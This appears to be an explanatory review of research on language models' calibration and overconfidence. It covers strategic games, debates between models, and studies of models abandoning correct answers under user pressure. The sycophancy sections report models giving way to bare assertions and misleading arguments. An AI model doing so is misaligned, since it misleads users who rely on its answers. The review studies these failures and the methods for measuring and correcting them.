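Apart from GPT-4, all the reinforcement-trained models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Developers of the largest models combine many kinds of reward and do not publish versions from before and after each training stage, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on those models.

Around May 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports for nine recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3). All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reported calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that their review is an illustration and not a full survey, and newer reports may include calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor noticed a similar omission in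 the reports for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Those models are trained partly on scores from AI judges, and the reports do not include whether the scores are calibrated.

Without this information, we can't tell whether the largest models are overconfident on plain questions, or whether their developers already use something like RLCR. Measuring overconfidence would take little extra work. Most of the benchmarks in the nine reports have answers that a program can check, so a developer would only need to record the model's confidence with each answer.

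## How do multi-turn games test a model?

In a multi-turn game, unlike in a trivia quiz, the best move depends on what the opponent will do, and the opponent can react to the model's earlier moves. Games are also easier to score than open conversation because the rules fix what each outcome is worth, a program can determine who won without a human judge, and researchers can calculate the best strategy for some games. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses games for these reasons. It also alters the design of popular games so that models cannot rely on strategies from their training data.

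### One turn, step by step

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. In each round, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. Each player also sets a threshold from 1 to 7 and challenges the opponent's claim if it reaches that threshold. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who catches a bluff earns 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the honest player earns 2.

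A turn begins with a prompt that gives the model the rules, the earlier rounds and its secret number, say 2. The model may then reason in text that the opponent does not see. A researcher studying calibration can ask the model to report a belief at this point, such as the probability that the opponent would challenge a claim of 4. Some games next allow messages. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players can make promises and then break them. The model then commits to an action, here a claim of 4 and a threshold of 5. Finally, a program computes the payoff. If the opponent honestly claims 3, the model's higher claim earns 3 points. But if the opponent's threshold is 4 or lower, the opponent catches the bluff and the model ends the round on −1.

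Recording these steps separately helps to locate a fault, though asking the model for its belief may change how it plays. In some prompts, Kempinski and colleagues instead told the model what the opponent would probably play and then asked for its move. A poor move is then unlikely to come from a wrong guess about the opponent.

### What to compare the result with

The simplest way to compare two players is a zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options. Two equally good players average zero in such a game, so a model that keeps losing is worse than its opponent in that matchup. Self-play scores can't measure skill in these games, because a model playing its own copy averages zero however badly it plays.

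An equilibrium solution is a stricter standard. Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved Strategic Claim exactly. In the equilibrium they found, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. When a player claims 6, the chance of a bluff is therefore

$$P(\text{bluff} \mid 6) = \frac{\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

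A challenge then gains $4 \times \frac{1}{3} - 2 \times \frac{2}{3} = 0$ on average, so the opponent does equally well by challenging or staying quiet. A solution like this holds only for the exact game the models played. The first version of the paper used different payoffs and gave 34% as the optimal bluffing rate for low numbers (1 to 3). The correct rate is two-thirds, and a best response to the strategy behind the 34% figure would gain about 1.05 points per round.

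The one-third is also a Bayesian benchmark, the belief a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing a claim of 6 from an opponent who plays the equilibrium. Against an opponent who claims 6 whenever they have a 1, 2 or 3, the correct belief is three-quarters. The models in this study bluffed with 11% to 73% of their low numbers, so a belief that is wrong by the equilibrium standard could be right about the actual opponent. This is a reason for caution about the belief errors that Kingston, Singh and Blair measured, since they also assumed an equilibrium opponent.

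A uniform guess is a much easier baseline to beat. After a claim of 3, the rules leave three possible numbers, and a guess based only on the rules would give each a one-third chance. If a model's stated beliefs score no better than that, they contain no useful information from the opponent's play.

Many studies only count wins against a fixed set of opponents. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve models against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini had the highest win rate, at 74.7% of its rounds. This doesn't show that o3-mini is hard to exploit, because another opponent may find a weakness that these three missed. The win rates also partly measured how well models followed the rules, because breaking a rule forfeited the round. Models that overspent their budget more often had much lower win rates (a correlation of −0.95), and Qwen-Plus, which had the lowest win rate, overspent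 in about half its turns.

A better test of exploitability is to train an opponent specifically to beat the model, though the opponent's average winnings are only a lower bound on the model's exploitability. Having humans play the same game can show whether a weakness is peculiar to models, but the result depends on how skilled and practised the humans are. To find out whether reinforcement learning caused a weakness, researchers would have to run the same game on versions of the model from before and after that training.

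### Quantal response equilibrium

An equilibrium player never picks an inferior action, but real players do. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. If $U(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$, the player chooses it with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}}$$

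The parameter $\lambda$ measures how sharply choices follow payoffs. When one of two actions is worth 1 point more, the player picks it 50% of the time at $\lambda = 0$, 73% at $\lambda = 1$ and 95% at $\lambda = 3$. These choice probabilities form an equilibrium because each player's expected payoffs account for the other's mistakes.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun give several reasons not to read $\lambda$ as a rationality score. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 divides the fitted $\lambda$ by 10, so values from games with different stakes are not comparable. Sampling temperature affects choices similarly to $\lambda$, and the researchers could not separate the two. The fit also depends on the payoffs that the researcher puts into the formula. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that cooperated about nine times in ten got a $\lambda$ of zero, the value for random play. This is because the formula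 usually gave defection the higher payoff, and it cannot represent a steady preference for the action with the lower payoff.

On rounds held out from the fitting, quantal response equilibrium also predicted choices no better than assuming that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate. A fitted $\lambda$ can summarise how a model played one game with one set of payoffs, but a high value doesn't show that the model worked out those payoffs.

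### Familiar games with altered payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors appear often in training data, so models may play them well from memory. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs or the names of the moves to see whether models would detect the change. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, two of them with and without extended thinking. One change turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

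| Model's move, opponent's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 6 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 2 |

Over 16 rounds against copies of themselves, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 scored 64 in the prisoner's dilemma and almost always 96 in the stag hunt, which are the totals for cooperating in every round. Georgousis and colleagues count high stag hunt totals as adaptation to the new payoffs, but a model that cooperates by default would get the same scores without taking the payoffs into account.

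Against a program that alternates between defecting and cooperating, the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect every time, which earns 64 points. DeepSeek R1 averaged between 61 and 64, depending on the prompt. In the stag hunt, the best strategy against the same program is to match its moves, which also earns 64. R1 averaged only 48 to 49, about what a player would get by defecting every time (48). It could have earned 56 without noticing the pattern, by cooperating every time. R1 seems to have carried its defection over from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. No other model did well in this stag hunt either, and the highest average under any prompt was 58.

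Georgousis and colleagues report that stronger models did well when only the names of the moves changed, with "stag" and "hare" replacing "cooperate" and "defect". However, the reported totals for this version reach 96 per player in games between copies of the same model, while the stated payoffs allow at most 64 for mutual cooperation. The models may have been playing with stag hunt payoffs, so these figures are poor evidence about the effect of changing the names.

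In rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever rock meets paper. At equilibrium, every move must do equally well. With probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ for rock, paper and scissors, that means

$$s - 3p = 0, \qquad 3r - s = 0, \qquad p - r = 0$$

The equilibrium is 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, which favours the one move that is never part of the tripled outcome. Georgousis and colleagues expected players who adapt to favour the moves with higher rewards. Many models kept playing each move about a third of the time. An opponent who always played paper would gain an average of two-thirds of a point per round against them, or 16 points over the 24 rounds. A separate version reversed which move beats which, so that scissors beat rock. Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, R1 became more erratic, while the newer Claude models stayed fairly steady, which suggests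 that some models rely on the familiar names more than others.

### Can models randomise?

A player can choose rock, paper and scissors equally often and still be predictable. Someone who cycles through them in order, for example, loses every round to an opponent who spots the cycle. A model may fail here because it doesn't identify randomising as the right strategy, or because it does but can't produce random choices.

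Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the two by supplying the randomness. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players secretly choose an unused horse, and the faster one scores a point. If one player picks at random, the pairings are random whatever the other does, so no strategy does better than another, and random play by both is an equilibrium. Before each move, the program suggested a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore.

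Yang then measured how closely the models followed the suggestions. With seven horses left, a model that ignores the suggestion will match it by chance 14% of the time. Yang assumed that a model trying to randomise would match it 66% of the time. Each match therefore multiplies the odds that the model is randomising rather than ignoring the suggestion by 4.6, and each mismatch divides them by 2.5.

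The weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions under every prompt. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used them much more when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium, especially against each other. Against weaker opponents they went back to choosing deliberately, which is sensible because random play gains nothing on average against any opponent. Following the hint shows that a model can act on the advice, but not that it would have found the strategy by itself. One person who played the game informally did find it after repeatedly losing with clever plans. This player began using prime numbers to choose horses, and the results evened out.

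The method would miss a model that randomised in its own way and ignored the suggestion. Each pair of models also played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

### When the test setup causes the result

The harness, meaning the prompts, tools and rules through which a model plays, can produce behaviour that does not come from the model. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found this in their own first release. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models used up the limit before giving an answer. When this happened, the program filled in a default move without warning. In Strategic Claim, 1,274 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,280 recorded moves were defaults.

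In the prisoner's dilemma, the default move was to defect, and 78% of Kimi's moves were defaults. Because its opponents mostly cooperated, Kimi appeared to dominate them, and the first release credited it with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that wasn't answering looked like an excellent bidder. The fault also raised other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points, because they beat an opponent that always made the same default move in Strategic Claim.

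The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the story in Strategic Claim with a formal description of the same rules, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate on low numbers rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59%. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dilemmas set in realistic stories. In games where self-interest conflicts with the common good, adding numerical payoffs to the stories made equilibrium choices 7.7 points more common and outcomes with the best combined payoff 10.6 points less common. When given only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium move, defection, in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A cooperation rate from one prompt therefore can't show how a model treats dilemmas in general.

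In games where both players had to pick the same option, they succeeded 85% of the time when the options always appeared in the same order. Shuffling the order lowered their success rate by 10.5 points on average, so some of the apparent coordination came from picking whatever was listed first.

Instructions about the model's role are just as hard to standardise. Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, and found that the same instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions. They also found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. A model may therefore cooperate often in self-play because it expects its opponent to choose as it does, and this cooperation may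 not carry over to other opponents.

Games with numerical payoffs can be scored without a judge, but researchers often use another language model to classify a player's reasoning or messages, and a judge may decide who wins a debate. Cobben and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, against two human experts on 60 samples of reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 and 0.72 between the judge and each expert, and 0.79 between the two experts. That is good agreement on a small sample, but it is little evidence of how the judge would handle a different task. GPT-5.1 wrote and screened the benchmark's scenarios and was also one of the models tested.

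### How many games are enough?

A lucky player can win several games in a row. Suppose a model truly wins 60% of its games and a researcher wants to tell this apart from 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of games needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

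Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 783 games, because halving the advantage from 10 points to 5 roughly quadruples the number of games needed. With only ten games, a player would need nine wins to pass the same test, and a player with a true win rate of 60% would win that many less than 5% of the time.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun state that 356 games are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that an observed win rate is within 7.2 percentage points of the true one. Each pair of models in their study played only 10 to 18 games of each type, so they pooled results across opponents to rate the models. In the tournament by Yuan and colleagues, o3-mini's win rate of 74.7% and o3's of 74.2% are effectively tied. Each model played about 360 rounds, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 2.3 points even if the rounds were independent. They weren't fully independent, because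 models could revise their strategies after seeing the previous round's result.

Researchers can remove much of the luck from card games with duplicate deals, in which the players play one round, then swap seats and replay it with the same cards. If the model wins 120 chips with the stronger hand and loses 80 when the opponent holds it, the model finishes 40 chips ahead. The strength of the cards can't explain the lead because each side held both hands. Swapping seats also cancels any advantage from acting first or last.

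Playing each hand twice with the seats swapped can greatly reduce the number of hands needed. Suppose the luck of the deal contributes a standard deviation of 100 chips to a hand's result, and the players' own random choices contribute 50. If swapping seats exactly reverses the luck of the deal, the average of a duplicate pair has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{2}$, or about 35 chips. The average of two unrelated hands has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(100^2 + 50^2)/2}$, or about 79, so matching the precision of the duplicate pairs would take five times as many unrelated hands. The second play has to start in a fresh conversation, or the model may remember what its opponent was holding.

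## What happens to confidence when an opponent argues back?

A debate has one winner, so the two debaters' true chances of winning add up to 100%. If both are sure of winning, at least one is overconfident, and a researcher can tell this without knowing who won. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) applied this test to ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

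### Sixty debates between ten models

The models debated six policy motions, such as whether G20 countries should join a single carbon market instead of each setting its own carbon tax. One model argued for the motion and the other against it. Each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. They wrote their openings without seeing each other's, but in later rounds they could read all the speeches from earlier rounds. After each speech, the model estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its estimate, and the opponent saw neither.

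In 60 debates between different models, average confidence was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. Confidence rose significantly in nine of the ten models. Gemma 3 27B rose the most, from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed near 65%. Both debaters finished above 50% in all 60 debates and above 75% in 37 of them.

Prasad and Nguyen say it is logically impossible for both sides to have a better than 75% chance of winning, because both have read the same transcript. That is slightly too strong, since each model gave its last estimate after writing its own final speech but before reading its opponent's. In any one debate, both could have had reason to give a high estimate.

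This excuse fails over many debates. Both debaters gave final estimates above 75% in 37 debates, and one debater did in 19 others, making 93 such estimates. Only one debater can win each debate, so at most 56 of the 93 estimates, or 60%, could have come from winners. If the models were calibrated, more than 75% of them would have come from winners. Exactly half of all debaters win, so the ECE must also be at least the gap between average confidence and 50%. That gap is 0.23 after the opening speeches and 0.33 after the final speeches.

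These figures do not depend on the judges' verdicts, which were unreliable. Prasad and Nguyen had six AI judges score each debate. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates, and they gave 71.7% of the wins to the side opposing the motion. We therefore can't tell which models estimated their own chances of winning most accurately.

The rise in confidence is a second sign of error. New evidence can raise or lower a good forecaster's estimate, but the forecaster can't expect it to rise on average, because anyone who expects to be more confident after the next round has reason to be more confident now. These models also started out overconfident, so properly weighing the opponent's case should have lowered their average confidence.

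### Debates against a copy

A strong model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. In one version, they told the model that its opponent was an equally competent copy. In another, they added that it therefore had exactly a 50% chance of winning. In a third, they showed each side's estimates to the opponent. Each version had 60 debates.

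| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copy, prompt states 50% odds | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copy, estimates public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Knowing that they faced a copy of themselves lowered the models' opening confidence, but their confidence still rose by 11 points over the debate. The version with public estimates gave almost the same result. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the prompt for that version also stated the 50% odds.

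When the prompt stated the odds as 50%, the average opening estimate was exactly 50.0%. A model can achieve this apparently perfect calibration by copying the number from the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model can work out its own chances. When o3-mini knew only that it faced a copy of itself, its estimate began at 70% and ended at 79%. When the prompt also stated the odds, it gave 50% after every opening and every final speech. Knowing that it faced a copy, which implied even odds, had much less effect than seeing the number. This is anchoring, in which an estimate stays close to a number already in view.

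The rise in average confidence from 50.0% to 57.1% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the ten models account for half of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, and each rose by about 18 points, so part of their movement was a correction towards 50%. The other eight models' average rose from 52.6% to 56.9%, and two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, ended where they began.

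Other prompts reduced the rise in confidence without stating the odds. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why their opponent could win, confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. When the prompt described the opponent as a highly skilled debater, although it was a copy of the same model, confidence rose from 63.9% to 70.6%.

### Were the models estimating their chances?

The prompts called each estimate a bet and asked the model to think of it as a dollar amount. According to an appendix, each debater began with 100 betting tokens, and the winner received both its own bet and its opponent's. The tokens bought nothing, but a model that took these rules seriously would have had no reason to bet its true probability. If $p$ is its chance of winning, $b$ its own bet and $b'$ its opponent's, its expected gain is

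$$p\,b' - (1-p)\,b$$

This falls as $b$ rises, so the best bet is zero unless victory is certain. The rules could also mean that a winner gains an amount equal to its own bet on top of the opponent's. The expected gain is then $(2p-1)b + p\,b'$. The best bet is therefore 100 when $p$ is above 50% and 0 when it is below, so neither version is a proper scoring rule.

Even so, most models probably treated the bet as a probability. Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the bets with the private explanations. In the debates between different models, Gemini found a mismatch in only 9.4% of the cases where the explanation included a numerical estimate. The rate was 20.4% when the bets were public.

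A more serious problem is that the models were assigned a side. The prompts also told them to say in the rebuttal why they win, and to explain in the final speech why any points they lost don't undermine their case. The models gave an estimate right after each of these speeches, so they may have given high numbers because they were still playing the role. In all four main versions, a model had to argue a side before it was asked for the odds. The experiment therefore can't separate bad judgment from staying in character. The small rise when models had to consider the opponent's case fits either explanation.

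Human debaters are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep in which US college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. That is below the models' opening average of 72.9% but close to the 64.1% the models gave when debating a copy of themselves. The human estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for the models' opening estimates. The comparison doesn't show whether people also become more confident as a debate goes on.

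The experiment is good evidence that these models reported far too much confidence, but not that this put them at a disadvantage, since nothing in the debate depended on their private estimates. It also can't show what caused the overconfidence. Reward models that favour confident answers may have contributed, but Prasad and Nguyen did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The debates took place between February and May 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

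### When should a model give way?

Models also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because someone objects. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model moves towards a user's view whether or not the user is right.

Giving way is sometimes correct, depending on how well the objections track errors. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and this user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

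$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57$$

When a user objects to an answer, the model should become less confident but keep the answer unless the user offers a better one. But if the user objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the objection carries no information, and a model that was 80% confident should stay at 80%.

### Calibration after an objection

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters short factual questions from three datasets. They replied to the answers with one of eight messages chosen at random, including "Are you certain about that?", an insult, and a suggestion of a different answer. These objections carried almost no information, because the models got one whether or not they were right.

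Zhang and colleagues measured ECE@T, the ECE of the answers given at turn $T$ alone. The table shows how ECE@T changed for Llama 3.1 8B between its first answer and its reply to one objection. The table also includes MTCal, the method they developed to correct the problem.

| Questions | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
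| SciQ | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| NQ | 0.24 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.06 |

One objection made calibration much worse. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence did not fall to match its lower accuracy. In about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so it ended up more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one.

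MTCal leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues sorted the answers at each turn into bins by token probability, calculated the share of correct answers in each bin, and trained the network to predict that share. An answer from a bin where 40% of answers were correct should therefore get a confidence near 40%. At the first two turns, MTCal's ECE stayed below 0.10 for all three models on all three datasets.

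Treating each turn separately was important. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the same network on data pooled from all turns, its overall ECE for Llama on TriviaQA was fairly low at 0.08, but its ECE was 0.21 at the second turn, just after someone had objected.

MTCal did more to match confidence to average accuracy than to separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it cut Llama's ECE over all turns from 0.09 to 0.03, but the Brier score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. The test used the same eight kinds of message as the training, so it is unclear how MTCal would handle an opponent with a new tactic. MTCal also needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

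Confidence can reasonably rise under challenge. In one example, a model answered that Henry IV was the first Lancastrian king and kept that answer through two objections, while MTCal's confidence rose from 65% to 69% and then 75%. When the model switched to a wrong answer, MTCal's confidence fell to 44%. If models tend to abandon wrong answers sooner than right ones, the answers that survive several objections are more likely to be right. Debaters can't all justify rising confidence this way, because their chances of winning have to average 50%.

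Zhang and colleagues also used MTCal to change what the model writes, with a method called ConfChat. At each step, it takes the five most likely next tokens and scores each one:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{token probability} + 0.6 \times \text{MTCal confidence}$$

After an objection, ConfChat also scores the tokens the model would have chosen in reply to the original question alone. It adds the two scores of any token that is a candidate in both cases, so the first answer keeps some influence. ConfChat raised accuracy on the first answer by 1.3% on average and kept it fairly stable in later turns. But a fair test needs to include valid corrections, because these objections weren't designed to supply the right answer, and a model that just repeated its first answer would also have done well.

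### Misleading and corrective arguments

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used a method called DuET-PD to test whether models resist arguments for wrong answers and accept arguments for right ones. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and on safety, such as which response avoids spreading misinformation. Each model then faced three turns of argument, for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. After each turn, the researchers asked the question again without adding this check to the conversation.

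| Model | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 24.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Average of nine | 79.3% | 93.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

Giving way had a clear cost. Misleading arguments cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions from 55.9% to 27.3%. (The paper says that GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27.3% of cases, but that is its share of all questions. It kept 49% of the answers it had got right.)

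Llama 3.1 8B accepted almost any answer to a knowledge question, right or wrong. GPT-4o was more selective, accepting corrections 34 points more often than it abandoned right answers. Some of this gap may come from the model's confidence rather than the quality of the arguments. A model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, so those answers should be easier to change in either direction.

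Every message began by stating that a particular option was correct, and one version offered no argument beyond that. Across both kinds of question, this bare assertion was enough to make the seven smaller, open models abandon 76.0% of their right answers. Adding an appeal to an authority such as a government agency left the rate at 76.0%, and adding an emotional appeal lowered it to about 66%. OpenAI's two models abandoned 32.2% of their right answers after bare assertion, 40.2% after appeals to authority and 40.9% after appeals to evidence. The content of an argument therefore made some difference to OpenAI's models, though here it made them abandon right answers more often.

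A model can easily be trained to resist everything. Tan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. When the pairs rewarded only resistance, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned just 0.7% of its right answers on safety, but it also accepted only 1.2% of corrections. When the pairs also rewarded accepting valid corrections, it abandoned 14.0% and accepted 70.3%. This balanced training worked less well on the knowledge questions, where Llama still abandoned 73.5% of its right answers. Prompting the model to be cautious lowered that rate only from 96.7% to 94.8%.

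### Asking for confidence can lower resistance

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found that asking a model how sure it is often makes it less careful about changing its answer. They tested six models on yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful language, using up to four turns of misleading persuasion. They measured resistance as the share of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

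The researchers then repeated the test and asked the models for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Averaged over six persuasion strategies, resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Under plain persuasion, which used none of these strategies, Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on hateful language fell from 61.1% to 4.9% when it was asked for confidence scores. GPT-4o-mini's resistance to plain persuasion on general facts hardly changed, from 84.0% to 82.9%. But when a system prompt also gave GPT-4o-mini a tendency towards confirmation bias, the request for confidence lowered its resistance from 85.3% to 36.1%.

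The effect was not universal, as Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B often resisted more when they had to give a confidence score. Mistral's resistance to plain persuasion on medical questions rose from 4.7% to 28.1%. Some of these gains may be misleading, because the measure counts a question as resisted if the model got it wrong from the start. If asking for confidence made a model's first answers worse, its resistance score would go up.

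Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for confidence may expose hidden doubts, or that the extra task may make it harder for a model to keep its answer, but they tested neither explanation. They found that confidence, which initially averaged 4.2 out of 5, usually fell before a model changed its answer. Developers could therefore use a falling score as a warning that a model is about to change its answer, though asking for the score may make the change more likely.

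### Can one account cover both failures?

The same model can show both failures. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence rose from 75.0% to 82.1% in debates against other models, but in the DuET-PD test it abandoned 71.3% of its correct answers on knowledge questions. The setting must explain much of the difference.

One possible explanation is that a model tends to be overconfident in whatever position the conversation has led it to take. In a debate, the prompt fixes the model's position, and the model keeps asserting in its own speeches that it is winning. When it answers a user, it can change its position, and the user keeps asserting that another answer is correct. This would explain why stating the odds in a prompt has such a strong effect, why bare assertion works so well on small models, and why Llama could be overconfident after giving in.

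Some of the evidence doesn't fit. Huang and colleagues found that stated confidence fell under persuasion, but it rose in the debates. The balance of assertions in the text can't alone explain that rise either. When a debater gives its first estimate, the text contains only its own speech. By its last estimate, the text contains three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's, so its confidence should have fallen if it depended on that balance.

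The experiments also differ in too many ways to identify which conditions matter. The debaters were assigned a side, faced a rival and estimated their chance of winning a debate with no known answer. In the persuasion tests, the models chose their own answers, faced a user and had to say which answer was right. The two setups also measured different kinds of confidence, because a debater can expect to win with a position it considers false without contradicting itself.

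Being assigned a side to argue is the most plausible cause of the rising confidence, but there was no comparison group without assigned sides. A user's authority is a weaker explanation for why models give way. When Huang and colleagues added a note saying that the persuader was a supervisor, Llama 3.3-70B's resistance on general facts fell from 45.3% to 31.6%, but Mistral 7B's rose from 8.9% to 27.4%. Models also give way when their first answer is right. In the DuET-PD test, most models abandoned most of their correct answers on knowledge questions.

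A better test would use one model and one set of questions with known answers. Researchers could assign the model a side in some conversations and let it choose in others, and attribute the same objection to either a user or a rival. Asking the model each time how likely it is to win and how likely its answer is to be right could show whether the role changes its judgment of the facts or only its estimate of its chances of winning.

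## Do false beliefs cost models in hidden-information games and betting?

In the debates, a model's private estimate of its chances had no consequences, but in a hidden-information game a model has to act on its beliefs, so a false one can make it lose. Joshi (2026) tested this in *Confident at the moment of action*, using a chess variant in which the most important piece is secret and comparing models' beliefs with their actions on the same turn.

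### Chess with a hidden royal piece

In Regent Chess, each player has one royal piece, the Regent, and wins by capturing the opponent's. The king starts as the Regent. From their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer royal status to any of their other pieces and still make a normal move that turn. They can transfer it again after 15 more moves. The software records every transfer, so Joshi could check afterwards which piece was the Regent at any point.

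On each turn, the model gave a move and a list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be. It assigned a probability to each square and a remainder to all the pieces it had not listed. The opponent was a scripted program whose moves did not depend on the model's beliefs. Joshi calls a model with particular settings a "seat". Seat S1 is Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Joshi chose for its low cost and ran at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply.

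S1 captured 62 pieces after giving each at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. It was right about none of the 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of the 40 in a second batch, which Joshi ran as a replication. A calibrated model would have been right about at least 31 on average. Over all its captures, S1 had a Brier score of 0.145, while a uniform guess over the opponent's remaining pieces would have scored 0.020. S1's score was about 7.1 times the uniform guess's in both batches.

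Joshi warns that captures are a biased sample of S1's beliefs. Players capture a piece partly because it is exposed, and exposed pieces are less likely to be the Regent. The uniform guess ignores this, so it doesn't measure how hard these pieces were to judge. Joshi therefore also scored every square S1 named on every turn except the opening ones, when the rules guarantee that the king is the Regent. S1's Brier score was still worse than the uniform guess's, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

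S1 misjudged the odds. It may have had no way to find the Regent, because even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat a uniform guess against this opponent. If so, S1 should have assigned a low probability to every piece instead of being sure.

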